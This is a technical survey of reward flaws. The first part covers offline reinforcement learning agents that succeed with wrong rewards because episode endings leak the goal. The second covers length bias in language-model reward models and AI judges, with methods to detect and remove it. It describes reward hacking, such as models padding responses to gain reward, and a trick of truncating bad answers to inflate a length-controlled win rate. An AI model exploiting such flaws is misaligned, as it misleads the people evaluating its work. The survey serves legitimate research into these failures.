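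The effect weakened when either condition was missing. CQL, a popular algorithm without the same guarantee of pessimism, failed almost completely with wrong rewards on Walker2d, a two-legged robot. When the recordings came from many different policies, agents could stay within them in several ways and generally needed the true reward to find a good one. In HalfCheetah, where every recording has 1,000 steps, agents with wrong rewards mostly did no better than the recorded behaviour.

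The same instinct can also make agents finish a task. In 15 robot-arm tasks, recordings of failures stopped after 500 steps, while the algorithm treated a success as if it could continue forever. The random and negated rewards were never negative, so the longer, failed runs had collected more reward. The two most pessimistic algorithms still generally succeeded about as often as behavioural cloning or more often.

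Some offline agents do well with an uninformative reward because they copy the data. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) tested AWR, an algorithm that reduces to behavioural cloning when all rewards are zero. On one Hopper data set, it scored 1,193 with a constant reward and 1,152 with the true one. The two scores were also close on a HalfCheetah data set, at 3,984 and 4,096, even though episode length carries no information there. An offline test with a constant reward therefore needs a behavioural cloning baseline. If the agent does better than cloning, as many of Li and colleagues' agents did, copying does not fully explain its performance.

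The researchers behind the AWR experiment used it to choose their benchmarks. On 12 of 17 data sets, removing the reward information cost less than 20% of the gap between the true-reward agent and the worst alternative, so they ran their main tests on the other five. Li and colleagues propose a measure for the same purpose:

$$\text{data bias} = \frac{J^*}{\max\left(J^* - \min(J_{\text{zero}}, J_{\text{random}}, J_{\text{negated}}),\ 0\right)}$$

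J* is the best achievable return, and the other three terms are the true returns of agents trained on each wrong reward. If the best return is 100 and the worst of the three agents gets 90, the measure is 10. If the worst agent gets 0, the measure is 1, and the data set is a fair test of reward learning.

### A procedure for testing

These experiments suggest five checks, which work best in combination:

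1. **Train on a constant.** Replace the learned reward with +1 on every step, keep everything else the same, and measure performance on the real task. A learned reward that does no better has added nothing useful. Zero is not always a neutral choice, because some algorithms pay a bonus for varied actions. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) notes that ending an episode forfeits this bonus and so acts as an extra penalty.
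2. **Flip the sign.** Train again on −1. If one sign succeeds and the other fails, the ending rule gives away much of the task. If both fail, as they should in a grid with both a goal and lava, a good result means more.
3. **Fix the horizon.** Retrain the agent with the learned reward and episodes of equal length. A large drop suggests that the agent relied on endings, though slower training can also lower the score.
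4. **Score a do-nothing policy.** Run it to the time limit and add up its learned rewards. This requires no training, and it shows directly whether idleness can outscore competent play.
5. **Regress learned return on episode length.** Use many policies, and include the true task score as a second variable if it is available. The coefficient on length then estimates what the reward pays for an extra step at the same level of performance.

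The regression is the easiest of these to misread. Across the four trained agents in Beam Rider, the correlation between episode length and predicted return is above 0.99, and the fitted line rises by 0.024 per step. Extending the line to the do-nothing policy's 99,994 steps gives a predicted return of about 2,400, but the learned reward gave that policy only 102.5, or 0.001 per step. Most of the correlation arose because better players last longer. True score is just as closely correlated with length in these four agents, so controlling for true score would not help without policies that play badly for a long time.

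### Evaluations in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still test imitation learning on tasks where the way an episode ends reveals something about the goal. *Enabling Off-Policy Imitation Learning with Deep Actor Critic Stabilization* (2025) uses BipedalWalker, where a fall ends the episode. *PROF* (2025) uses a language model to write reward code for offline imitation on Hopper and Walker2d, and the prompt includes the rule that an episode ends when the robot is "unhealthy", such as when its body drops too low. Revealing this rule matters less here than it would elsewhere because the prompt also includes the goal of moving forward. The recorded data is the greater concern, since Li and colleagues had already shown that offline agents can do well on these two robots with wrong rewards.

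Other evaluations make the role of survival easier to see. *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?* (2026) reports a Walker2d controller's average episode length, 186 steps, alongside its score. *ROOT* (2026) scores Hopper by multiplying average forward speed by average survival, so a robot that stands still for all 1,000 steps gets zero instead of a third of the expert's score.

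*On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) directly compares episodes that can end early with episodes that cannot, though it tests a training technique rather than a learned reward. The technique, which relabels past experience with different goals, did much more harm on Hopper when falls ended the episode (a standardised effect of −2.86) than when they did not (−0.51). It also did great harm on two robots whose episodes never end early, so early endings worsened the problem but did not cause it.

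## Length bias in reward models for language models

A chatbot's response usually gets a single score, however long it is, so a constant cannot accumulate over its words. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the standard formula for the policy that this kind of training aims at:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here x is the prompt, y is a response, π_ref is the language model before training, and β sets how strongly training penalises moving away from π_ref. A constant added to the scores of all responses to a prompt cancels when the weights are scaled to sum to 1, even if the constant differs between prompts.

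A reward term that grows with response length does not cancel. In the first section's example, padding added 2 points to a response's score. Training then multiplies the odds of the padded response over the unpadded one by about 7 at β = 1 and about 55 at β = 0.5. Length bias, unlike the effect of a reward offset, has to come from what the reward model has learned about text.

### Padding, explanation and detail

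Length bias is the change in a response's score when its length grows and its useful content does not:

$$\text{length bias} = R(x, y_{\text{long}}) - R(x, y_{\text{short}})$$

The two responses have to be equally useful for the prompt x. The reward model can also give the longer response a lower score, in which case it penalises length for its own sake.

Suppose a user asks why ice floats, and the short answer is that ice is less dense than water. A padded answer praises the question, states the same fact twice and offers further help. If a reward model scores the padded answer higher, the difference is length bias, because the padding adds no information.

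A fuller answer adds that water takes up more room when it freezes because its molecules lock into an open lattice. This answer is longer and more useful, so it deserves a higher score. Only the part of the increase that exceeds the value of the explanation is bias, and the two scores alone are not enough to measure it.

A reward model should clearly prefer a fuller answer when the user asks for a detailed explanation, but the same detail is unwanted when they ask for one short sentence. Padding is useless in both cases. A correction that subtracts a fixed amount of reward per word treats all these cases alike, so it will be wrong for some of them.

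### How much of the improvement was length

Researchers had noticed that language models write longer responses after training on human feedback, but they mostly put this down to the training algorithm. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, investigated whether the reward model was responsible. They used three sets of comparisons and trained a separate reward model on each. They then used PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, to train a language model against each reward model. The table gives lengths in tokens, which are words or parts of words:

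| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Long answers to general questions | Technical questions | Conversation |
| Source of preferences | Human raters | Upvotes on a website | A model prompted to write better and worse replies |
| Number of comparisons | 19,600 | 100,000 | 40,000 |
| Average length before training | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after training | 230 | 257 | 94 |
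| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

Singhal and colleagues calculated the last row by grouping responses by length, in ranges of 20 tokens, and comparing the average reward before and after training within each group. If a model has only learned to write more, its responses score no better than responses of the same length from before training, which is almost exactly what happened on WebGPT.

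The 2% is less precise than it looks, because training lengthened the WebGPT responses so much that few groups contained many responses from both before and after training. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with a stronger penalty for drifting from the original model, which kept responses shorter. The shares were then 15%, 57% and 19%. The higher figure for Stack may partly reflect a length limit, since its responses were already close to the maximum before training.

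These shares do not measure length bias directly. Responses that explain more also tend to be longer, so some of the gain attributed to length may have been deserved. Singhal and colleagues' next experiment dropped the learned reward altogether and paid the language model only for getting close to a target length L:

$$R^*(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

On WebGPT the target was 156 tokens, so a response of that length received 1 and a response half as long received 0.5. The table shows how often simulated judges preferred each model's responses to those of the model before training:

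| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Length reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Length reward, no penalty for drifting | 53% | 58% | 51% |
| No training, longest of eight responses | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The length reward did about as well as the learned one, although it contained no information about what people prefer. Given the last row, this is unlikely to be only because the judges liked long responses. On WebGPT, the longest of eight responses averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of the time, while the model trained on length averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Training on length must therefore have changed the text in other ways. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for drifting ruled out repetitive text, so the model had to fill the extra space with more description.

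The experiment has two main limits. Every language model in it was built on Llama-7B, a small model from 2023, and larger models may have learned more from the same feedback. The judges were 12 simulated annotators running on OpenAI's models, and Singhal and colleagues warn that these annotators may have their own length bias. The close match could therefore mean that the reward models had learned little besides length, or that the judges could not detect what else the reward models had learned.

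### Changing the training and the data

Singhal and colleagues then tried to stop responses from getting longer. Four of their changes affected the reinforcement learning stage: a stronger penalty for drifting from the initial model, a penalty on length, rescaled rewards, and leaving out long responses. On WebGPT, three of these cut the average length from 230 tokens to between 120 and 128. But responses were always longer than before training, and the reward was always lower than with ordinary training. The length penalty kept the model from improving its reward at all on two of the three datasets.

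This suggested that the problem lay in the reward models, so they changed the comparisons instead. Length balancing discards comparisons until the longer response wins as often as the shorter one for every size of length difference. Random pairing adds comparisons in which a response to the prompt beats a response to some other prompt. A third method trains only on comparisons about which an earlier reward model was unsure. In the table, the percentage is the reward model's accuracy, and the number in brackets is the correlation between length and reward among eight responses to the same prompt:

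| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always choose the longer response | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Ordinary reward model | 61.5% (0.72) | 70% (0.55) | 80% (0.67) |
| Length balancing | 52.6% (−0.13) | 61.9% (−0.09) | 73.1% (0.62) |
| Random pairing | 62.5% (0.35) | 72.6% (0.37) | 80% (0.43) |
| Unsure comparisons only | 58.8% (0.67) | 59.5% (0.31) | 77.2% (0.57) |

Balancing removed the correlation on WebGPT and Stack but barely changed it on RLCD. On WebGPT it also left the reward model's accuracy barely above chance, so the model seems to have had little else to learn from once length stopped being useful. Balancing clearly worked on Stack, where a language model trained with the balanced reward model wrote 148 tokens on average, fewer than before training, and judges preferred its responses to those from ordinary training 57% of the time. A reward model can evidently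 learn something other than length if the data contain it.

Singhal and colleagues take the RLCD result as a sign that length bias can be hard to eliminate. The preference for longer text could also be partly legitimate, because RLCD's rejected replies came from prompts that asked for unhelpful output. A reward model may have learned from them to reward helpful detail, which makes text longer. A correlation between length and reward is consistent with both explanations.

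### Where the bias comes from

Human raters are one likely source of length bias. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) reports an experiment in which people read an AI system's answers with explanations of different lengths. Longer explanations made them more confident that the answers were correct, but no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. The experiment did not ask people to choose between responses, but a rater who trusts long answers more will presumably choose them more often.

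Imbalanced data can produce length bias even without such a habit. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) uses a dataset of human preferences in which the longer response won 58% of comparisons. A reward model given only which response was longer would best fit these data by scoring the longer one log(0.58/0.42), or about 0.32 points, higher. Even this small lead creates steady pressure towards longer text, because reinforcement learning favours whatever raises the score.

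Reward models may rely on length more than the imbalance justifies because length is easy to learn. Singhal and colleagues recorded how confidently a reward model predicted each comparison over several rounds of training. Most predictions stayed close to a tie. The confident predictions mostly favored the longer response, as did the great majority of the confident predictions that were wrong. A few easy comparisons may therefore have shaped the reward model more than the many hard ones.

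When developers use an AI judge to label comparisons, a reward model trained on those labels can learn any bias the judge has towards longer answers. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) reviews earlier work in which GPT-4, used as a judge, favoured longer answers over shorter ones of comparable quality, and sometimes favoured longer answers that were wrong.

Using a larger model does not seem to solve the problem. *Penalizing Length* (2025) tested three sizes of a model that scores translations. From smallest to largest, they preferred the shorter translation 51.6%, 53.8% and 54.7% of the time on average. The direction of the bias varied by language, and the affected languages changed with model size. Because all three models were trained on the same data, the paper concludes that the data are the root cause. The same reasoning applies to chatbot reward models, although they do a different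 job.

### Telling useful length from padding

Reward models arguably should often prefer longer responses. Zhao and colleagues, who developed a method for removing length bias, acknowledge that people tend to rate thorough explanations with supporting evidence above brief, vague answers. Users also sometimes ask for detail. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* describes research that separated how desirable a response is regardless of length from how much information it contains, and found that longer responses won mainly because they contained more information.

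*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) examines AI judges that compare answers about images. The judges tended to choose the more informative answer even when it did not fit the picture. On a set of comparisons where the more informative answer was misleading half the time, their accuracy fell to slightly above guessing. This fault also produces a preference for long answers, but it is different from length bias, and removing padding would not fix it.

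Ordinary comparisons cannot show how much of a preference for length is justified. Lamparth and colleagues call a feature spurious if it does not help predict the true reward once the prompt and the response's other features are known. They point out that preference data alone cannot fully identify which features make a response better. If the winning response is both longer and clearer, the rater may have preferred it for either reason.

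Researchers therefore edit responses to change the length and see what happens to the score. The difficulty is that a language model asked to lengthen a response may also correct its spelling or change its tone. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, deal with this by rewriting twice. For a short response, the language model writes a longer version and then shortens that version again:

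$$\text{effect of length} = R(\text{lengthened}) - R(\text{lengthened, then shortened})$$

Both versions have been through the rewriter, so any corrections it makes every time cancel out. Reber and colleagues prove that the average of this difference is the true causal effect if the incidental changes do not depend on the direction of the rewriting and their effect on the score adds to the other effects. They found that directly comparing long and short responses gives a much larger effect of length than their method does. However, the first condition is doubtful for length, because a rewriter may add facts when it lengthens text and drop them when it shortens text.

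The same difficulty affects *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025), which used double rewriting to produce wordier versions of responses to 100 questions. In its example, a short answer lists three benefits of exercise. The wordy version also mentions jogging, a daily duration of 30 minutes and a stress hormone, which a reader might reasonably value. It therefore helps that people also voted on the same pairs. If they prefer the longer version as often as the reward model does, the reward model has at least represented their preferences correctly, though those preferences may be wrong too.

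Questions with a known answer give a cleaner test of length bias, because a researcher can change the length of a response while holding its correctness fixed. Another approach is to test both padded responses, where the longer version is no better, and shortened responses, where the longer version is more complete. A judge without length bias should rate a padded response the same as the original or slightly lower, and still rate a complete response above its shortened version.

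### Reward models in 2025 and 2026

Reward models trained in the ordinary way still favour length. Zhao and colleagues trained two such models. The one built on Qwen2.5-7B was 80.7% accurate when people had preferred the longer response and 56.9% accurate when they had preferred the shorter one. For the one built on Gemma2-9B, the figures were 80.9% and 47.6%. Even if comparisons are harder when the shorter response wins, difficulty alone would push accuracy towards 50%, not below it, so it would not explain the Gemma2-9B model's 47.6%.

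They also found that reward rose steeply with length up to about 100 tokens, then levelled off, and in some cases fell slightly for longer responses. Part of this curve may be justified, since very short responses often leave out something important.

Some recent reward models have the opposite bias. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five of them on school mathematics problems. For each problem they had an incorrect solution of about 184 words, a correct one of about 171 words, and a wordy version of the correct one, about 477 words long. The table gives the percentage of problems for which each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one:

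| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Wordy correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |

DeBERTa, a reward model from 2023, could not distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones of similar length, but usually chose the correct one when it was much longer. The four newer models became less accurate when the correct solution was wordy. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long responses, and Fein and colleagues suggest that this went too far. The models' choices can't be defended as a reasonable preference for concise solutions, because the other solution was wrong. However, if the rewriting introduced mistakes into some of the correct solutions, the models might have been right to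 reject those, which would explain part of the fall in accuracy.

The training data seem to matter more than the underlying language model. Both Llama reward models use Llama 3.1 8B, yet wordiness lowered the accuracy of one by 7.5 percentage points and the other by 25.

A reward model can penalize padding and still give higher scores to longer responses overall. Skywork-Llama-8B gave lower scores to wordy mathematics, but across the varied responses of a standard benchmark its scores had a correlation of 0.27 with length. Good responses in the benchmark may have been longer. When Fein and colleagues instead compared 64 responses to the same prompt, the correlation between length and reward averaged 0.10 in absolute value across the five models. In 2023, Singhal and colleagues had found correlations between 0.55 and 0.72. The two studies used different prompts and models, so their results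 are not strictly comparable, but a drop this large suggests that the crude preference for length has become much weaker.

A clear length bias does not always make a reward model less accurate. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) found that every reward model it tested favoured the longer option on a set of questions about utilitarian ethics. Each extra token added between 0.07 and 0.14 to the log-odds of choosing an option, so ten extra tokens would raise an even chance to between 67% and 80%. Yet the paper estimates that the models' accuracy would have changed by at most 0.03 if the options had been equally long. The bias presumably helped about as often as it hurt on these questions, but reinforcement learning would not preserve that balance, because a language model can lengthen its responses whenever doing so raises its reward.

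### AI judges that disagree about length

Developers also use general-purpose language models as judges, both to compare chatbots and to supply training feedback. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested three such judges and four reward models and report that, overall, the models preferred the wordier response 60.1% of the time. The judges' choices differed from people's most on length and vagueness. The models preferred lists and other structure more often, 89.5% of the time, though people's votes agreed with theirs more closely on structure than on length.

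Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, found that the direction depends on the model. Five judges each compared 50 answers with padded versions about 2.8 times as long. The score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one, so 0 means no bias. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested the same five models and 16 others on MT-Bench, a benchmark of ordinary chatbot answers. They measured the correlation between the difference in length and the judge's verdict:

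| Judge | Soumik: padded answers | Norman and colleagues: ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 0.001 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 0.003 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 0.001 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.003 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.004 |

Soumik also gave the judges 25 complete answers alongside versions cut to about 40% of their length. All five judges chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time. Llama and the two Gemini models could therefore recognise a more complete answer, but they also favoured one that was merely longer. Claude Sonnet 4's negative score is weak evidence that it prefers brevity, since the difference is six pairs out of 50. The scores of +0.40 and +0.44 are differences of 20 and 22 pairs, which are much harder to attribute to chance.

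Norman and colleagues report correlations below 0.011 for all 21 judges, including models released as recently as March 2026, and recommend that developers stop treating length bias as a leading concern in standard comparisons. Their test covers far more models and comparisons than Soumik's but is less informative about length bias, because length is confounded with quality in ordinary answers. A judge that rewards padding but penalises rambling errors could show no overall correlation.

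The correlations are also suspiciously small. With the benchmark's 2,391 comparisons, even a judge that ignored length completely would typically show a correlation of about 0.02, positive or negative, by chance. Norman and colleagues showed each pair of answers in both orders. If the two orders cancelled out in their calculation, the correlation would be near zero for any judge. They caution that they used only one set of instructions and that the result does not show that length bias is solved.

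A judge's instructions affect its score. When Soumik asked the judges to reason step by step before deciding, Claude Sonnet 4's score rose from −0.12 to +0.06 with one prompt and +0.14 with another. GPT-4o's rose from −0.04 to +0.26 and +0.28. Norman and colleagues switched off built-in reasoning in several of their newest judges, so their results may not apply to those models in normal use. A correction tuned to one judge and one prompt could therefore make another judge's bias worse.

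## Detecting and removing length bias in reward models

The simplest test for length bias is the correlation between a reward model's scores and the lengths of the responses. A high correlation may be justified, because better responses are often longer, and a correlation of zero can hide a bias. Suppose a reward model gives these invented scores:

| | Shorter response | Longer response |
|---|---|---|
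| Prompt A | 100 words, score 1.0 | 200 words, score 2.0 |
| Prompt B | 300 words, score 0.5 | 400 words, score 1.5 |

The correlation between length and reward across all four responses is zero, even though the longer response to each prompt scores one point higher. The correlation within each prompt matters more, because training compares a response only with other responses to the same prompt.

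Overall accuracy can mislead too. *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) uses test data in which people preferred the longer response 66% of the time, so always picking the longer response would be 66% accurate. An ordinary reward model was 70.1% accurate overall, but its accuracy was 86.8% when people had preferred the longer response and 39.3% when they had preferred the shorter one. A correction should narrow this gap, but a narrow gap doesn't prove that a reward model has learned anything, since choosing at random would be 50% accurate in both cases.

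Rewriting a response at a different length tests for length bias more directly, but it can also change the content. For open-ended questions, the usual alternative is to keep the original responses and adjust for length statistically.

### A win rate at equal length

AlpacaEval is a test in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a chatbot's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) shows how easily length affects the result. The baseline model's win rate against itself is 50% by definition, but telling it to answer in as much detail as possible raised the rate to 64.3%, and telling it to be concise lowered it to 22.9%.

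To adjust for this, they fitted a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts. For an instruction x, the predicted probability that model m beats baseline b is

$$P = \sigma\!\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_{m,b}\tanh\!\left(\frac{\text{len}_m - \text{len}_b}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

Here σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model. The θ terms measure how good each model is in general. The middle term measures the effect of length. In it, s is the standard deviation of the length differences, φ sets the size of the effect, and tanh makes each extra word matter less as the difference grows. In the last term, γ measures how hard the instruction is, and the ψ terms let difficulty affect the two models differently. The length-controlled win rate is the average predicted probability with the length term set to zero.

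Suppose the θ and ψ terms add up to 0.2, φ is 0.8, and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term is then 0.61, which raises the predicted chance of winning from 55% to 69%.

After this adjustment, the baseline model's win rate was 51.6% with the detailed prompt and 41.9% with the concise one. The rankings' correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote between anonymous chatbots, rose from 0.94 to 0.98 over 38 models, although the evidence for this improvement is only moderate (p = 0.07).

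The regression attributes to length anything that varies with it, so it can also remove credit for useful content. A developer can exploit this by cutting off a model's bad answers after a few characters, so that the regression attributes the losses to length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the ordinary win rate was 3.7% but the length-controlled win rate was 25.9%. Penalising large values of φ lowered the length-controlled rate to 12.2%. Fein and colleagues add that the adjustment comes from all the instructions together, so it may be wrong for an individual prompt.

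### Separating length from quality during training

Chen and colleagues gave their reward model two outputs, r_Q for quality and r_L for length. Training uses the sum of the two to predict which response people prefer, and it minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}(r_Q + r_L) + \lambda_L\left(|\rho(r_Q, \text{len})| - \rho(r_L, \text{len})\right) + \lambda_O\,|W_Q W_L^{\top}|$$

The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry loss. In the second, ρ is the correlation within a batch of responses, so training pushes r_L to follow length and r_Q to be uncorrelated with it. The weights W_Q and W_L produce r_Q and r_L, and the third term makes these two outputs draw on different features of the text. After training, the developer discards r_L and uses r_Q as the reward.

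The length output reduces how much r_Q learns from comparisons that length already explains. If r_L scores the longer response 2 higher, the predicted chance that people prefer it is already 88%. If they did prefer it, the training gradient on r_Q is only about a quarter as large as it would be if the two scores were tied.

One method removes the correlation between a reward model's scores and response length across a batch of different prompts. It reduced the rank correlation from 0.42 to 0.01, while overall accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. But when people had preferred the shorter response, accuracy rose only from 39.3% to 45.4%, still worse than chance. One possible reason is that removing the correlation across a batch can leave a bias within each prompt.

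Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, used two separate models instead of two outputs, a method called a product of experts. They combined the outputs of a main model and a bias model during training:

$$\hat r = \text{softmax}(\log r_{\text{main}} + \log r_{\text{bias}})$$

The main model had 7 billion parameters and the bias model only 560 million. The bias model was also trained with a higher learning rate, which favours simple patterns, and with random noise added to its input, which obscures the meaning of the text but not its length. It was discarded before reinforcement learning. However, the method does not specifically train the bias model to learn length, so the bias model may absorb any easy pattern, including one that the main model should have learned.

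Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, start from a causal definition: changing only the length of a response should not change its score. They cannot observe the same response at two lengths, so they enforce something that follows from the definition, which is that scores should have the same distribution at every length. They sort responses into M groups by length and minimise

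$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} + \lambda\sum_{m,m'}\text{MMD}(P_m, P_{m'})$$

where P_m is the distribution of scores in group m. MMD, or maximum mean discrepancy, measures how far apart two distributions are, including differences in shape as well as in average. The penalty can do harm if long responses really are better, because it still pushes their scores towards those of short ones. Wang and colleagues also tested a version that applies the penalty separately to preferred and rejected responses. In that version, long responses can score higher on average if people preferred more of them.

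A reward model may favour length up to some point and then stop, so removing a straight-line relationship can leave part of the bias in place. Zhao and colleagues fit the shape of the relationship with a method called FiMi-RM:

1. Train an ordinary reward model r, including its length bias.
2. Train a small network f, whose only input is the length of a response, so that its output correlates as strongly as possible with the reward.
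3. Train the reward model to minimise the Bradley–Terry loss plus |ρ(r, f)|, which pushes its scores away from anything f can predict. Alternate between training f and training r every eight steps.

The table gives accuracy on their test data:

| | Longer response preferred | Shorter response preferred | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B, ordinary | 80.9% | 47.6% | 66.4% |
| Gemma2-9B, ODIN | 76.8% | 56.7% | 67.8% |
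| Gemma2-9B, FiMi-RM | 69.1% | 66.4% | 67.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | 80.7% | 56.9% | 70.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ODIN | 78.6% | 59.5% | 70.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, FiMi-RM | 73.6% | 65.7% | 69.8% |

FiMi-RM nearly closed the gap on Gemma2-9B, although part of the preference for longer responses may be justified.

Response-conditioned training takes another approach and teaches the reward model when length is appropriate. Ordinary comparisons use one prompt and two responses, whereas this method uses one response and two prompts. For example, a 150-word response obeys a prompt that asks for at most 200 words but breaks one that asks for at most 100. Training minimises

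$$-\log\sigma\left(r(x_{\text{obeyed}}, y) - r(x_{\text{broken}}, y)\right)$$

Because the response y is the same in both terms, a general preference for long text can't help the reward model get the comparison right. The model has to relate the length of y to what the user asked for. But many prompts don't mention length, and for those the reward model still depends on what it learned from ordinary comparisons.

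### Subtracting length from a finished score

Developers can also correct an existing reward model without retraining it. A length penalty subtracts the same amount for every word or character. Post-hoc calibration, which Huang and colleagues introduced, estimates how much to subtract at each length. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, compare both methods with one of their own. To calibrate the score of a 150-word response, the program fits a line to the scores of responses with similar lengths, giving most weight to the closest ones, and subtracts the line's value at 150 words:

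$$r_{\text{corrected}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \hat b(\text{len}(y))$$

This assumes that the average relationship between length and reward is all bias. In the following invented example, the reward model's score is the real value of an answer plus a bias of 0.005 per word:

| Answer | Words | Real value | Score | Minus 0.005 per word | Minus 0.013 per word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 50 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
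| Padded | 150 | 1.0 | 1.75 | 1.0 | −0.20 |
| Fuller | 150 | 1.6 | 2.35 | 1.6 | 0.40 |

Subtracting 0.005 per word recovers the real values. But if 100 extra words in the data used to fit the line usually add 0.8 in real value as well as 0.5 in bias, the fitted slope is 0.013 per word. Subtracting 0.013 per word puts the fuller answer below the short one, even though its real value is higher.

Shinoda and colleagues found a similar pattern on RM-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether reward models can ignore style. In its easy comparisons the better response has the more elaborate style, and in its hard ones the worse response does. Calibrating the reward model FsfairX raised its accuracy on the hard comparisons from 49.8% to 80.1%, but lowered it on the easy ones from 88.4% to 59.6%. Overall accuracy stayed at 71.3%. On another benchmark, RewardBench, calibration raised the same model's overall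 accuracy from 86.7% to 90.1%, so the benefit depends on which comparisons a benchmark contains.

### Editing the reward model's internal activity

A reward model represents each response internally as a long list of numbers, called activations, and calculates the score from them. Fein and colleagues looked for a direction in these numbers that corresponds to wordiness. They averaged the activations for wordy correct solutions to mathematics problems, subtracted the average for concise ones, and scaled the result to length 1. If p is this direction and h holds the activations for a new response, the correction is

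$$h_{\text{corrected}} = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

If h and p each had only two numbers, h = (3, 4) and p = (1, 0) would give (0, 4). The reward model then calculates its score from the corrected activations.

They repeated their test of how often each reward model scores a correct solution above an incorrect one when the correct solution is wordy. They also measured the rank correlation between length and reward on RewardBench2, a benchmark with much more varied prompts:

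| Reward model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Correlation before | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 83.7% | 46.6% | 0.611 | 0.067 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 67.7% | 69.8% | 0.267 | 0.305 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 67.5% | 75.9% | 0.465 | 0.496 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 71.0% | 81.4% | 0.296 | 0.305 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 56.2% | 75.5% | 0.369 | 0.441 |

DeBERTa's lower accuracy suggests that the correction worked, because its earlier accuracy came from favouring length. Three of the four newer models improved significantly on wordy solutions, and their accuracy on concise ones hardly changed.

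On RewardBench2, however, the correlation with length rose significantly for AllenAI-Llama-8B. This is not necessarily a failure, since removing a penalty on wordy responses should raise their scores. But the model's accuracy also fell, from 79.8% to 77.9%. Fein and colleagues considered such drops acceptable because they were within five percentage points, which is a generous margin.

Removing one direction from a reward model's activations does not always remove all the information about length. Fein and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell wordy from concise solutions using these activations, removed the direction it used, and trained a second one. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, the second classifier did no better than chance, but for the small Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, it still ranked a wordy solution above a concise one 77% of the time.

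In April 2026, Shinoda and colleagues proposed editing individual neurons. With 500 examples, they found the neurons whose activity was most strongly correlated with length or with one of four other features: paragraph breaks, words repeated from the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. When the reward model scores a new response, their program replaces the activity of these neurons with its median over the examples. If m* stands for these fixed values, the comparison between two responses becomes

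$$r(y_1, m^*) - r(y_2, m^*)$$

The edits changed 1.7% of the neurons in GRM, a reward model with 2 billion parameters, and less than 0.1% of those in the larger FsfairX. They avoided the large losses that calibration caused on easy comparisons, but removed little length bias. When the shorter response was better, FsfairX's accuracy on RewardBench rose only from 77.9% to 78.0%, compared with 86.0% after calibration.

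### Length terms in direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. It uses the formula for the ideal policy in reverse, so that the policy itself implies a reward:

$$R(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \text{a constant for each prompt}$$

Putting this reward into the Bradley–Terry formula gives a loss that depends only on the language model. There is no separate score to correct, so a length correction has to go into the loss. Zhao and colleagues mention one such term, which Park and colleagues introduced. If training aims to maximise R − α|y|, where |y| is the length of the response, then the implied reward gains a term α|y|, and the predicted preference becomes

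$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} + \alpha\left(|y_w| - |y_l|\right)\right)$$

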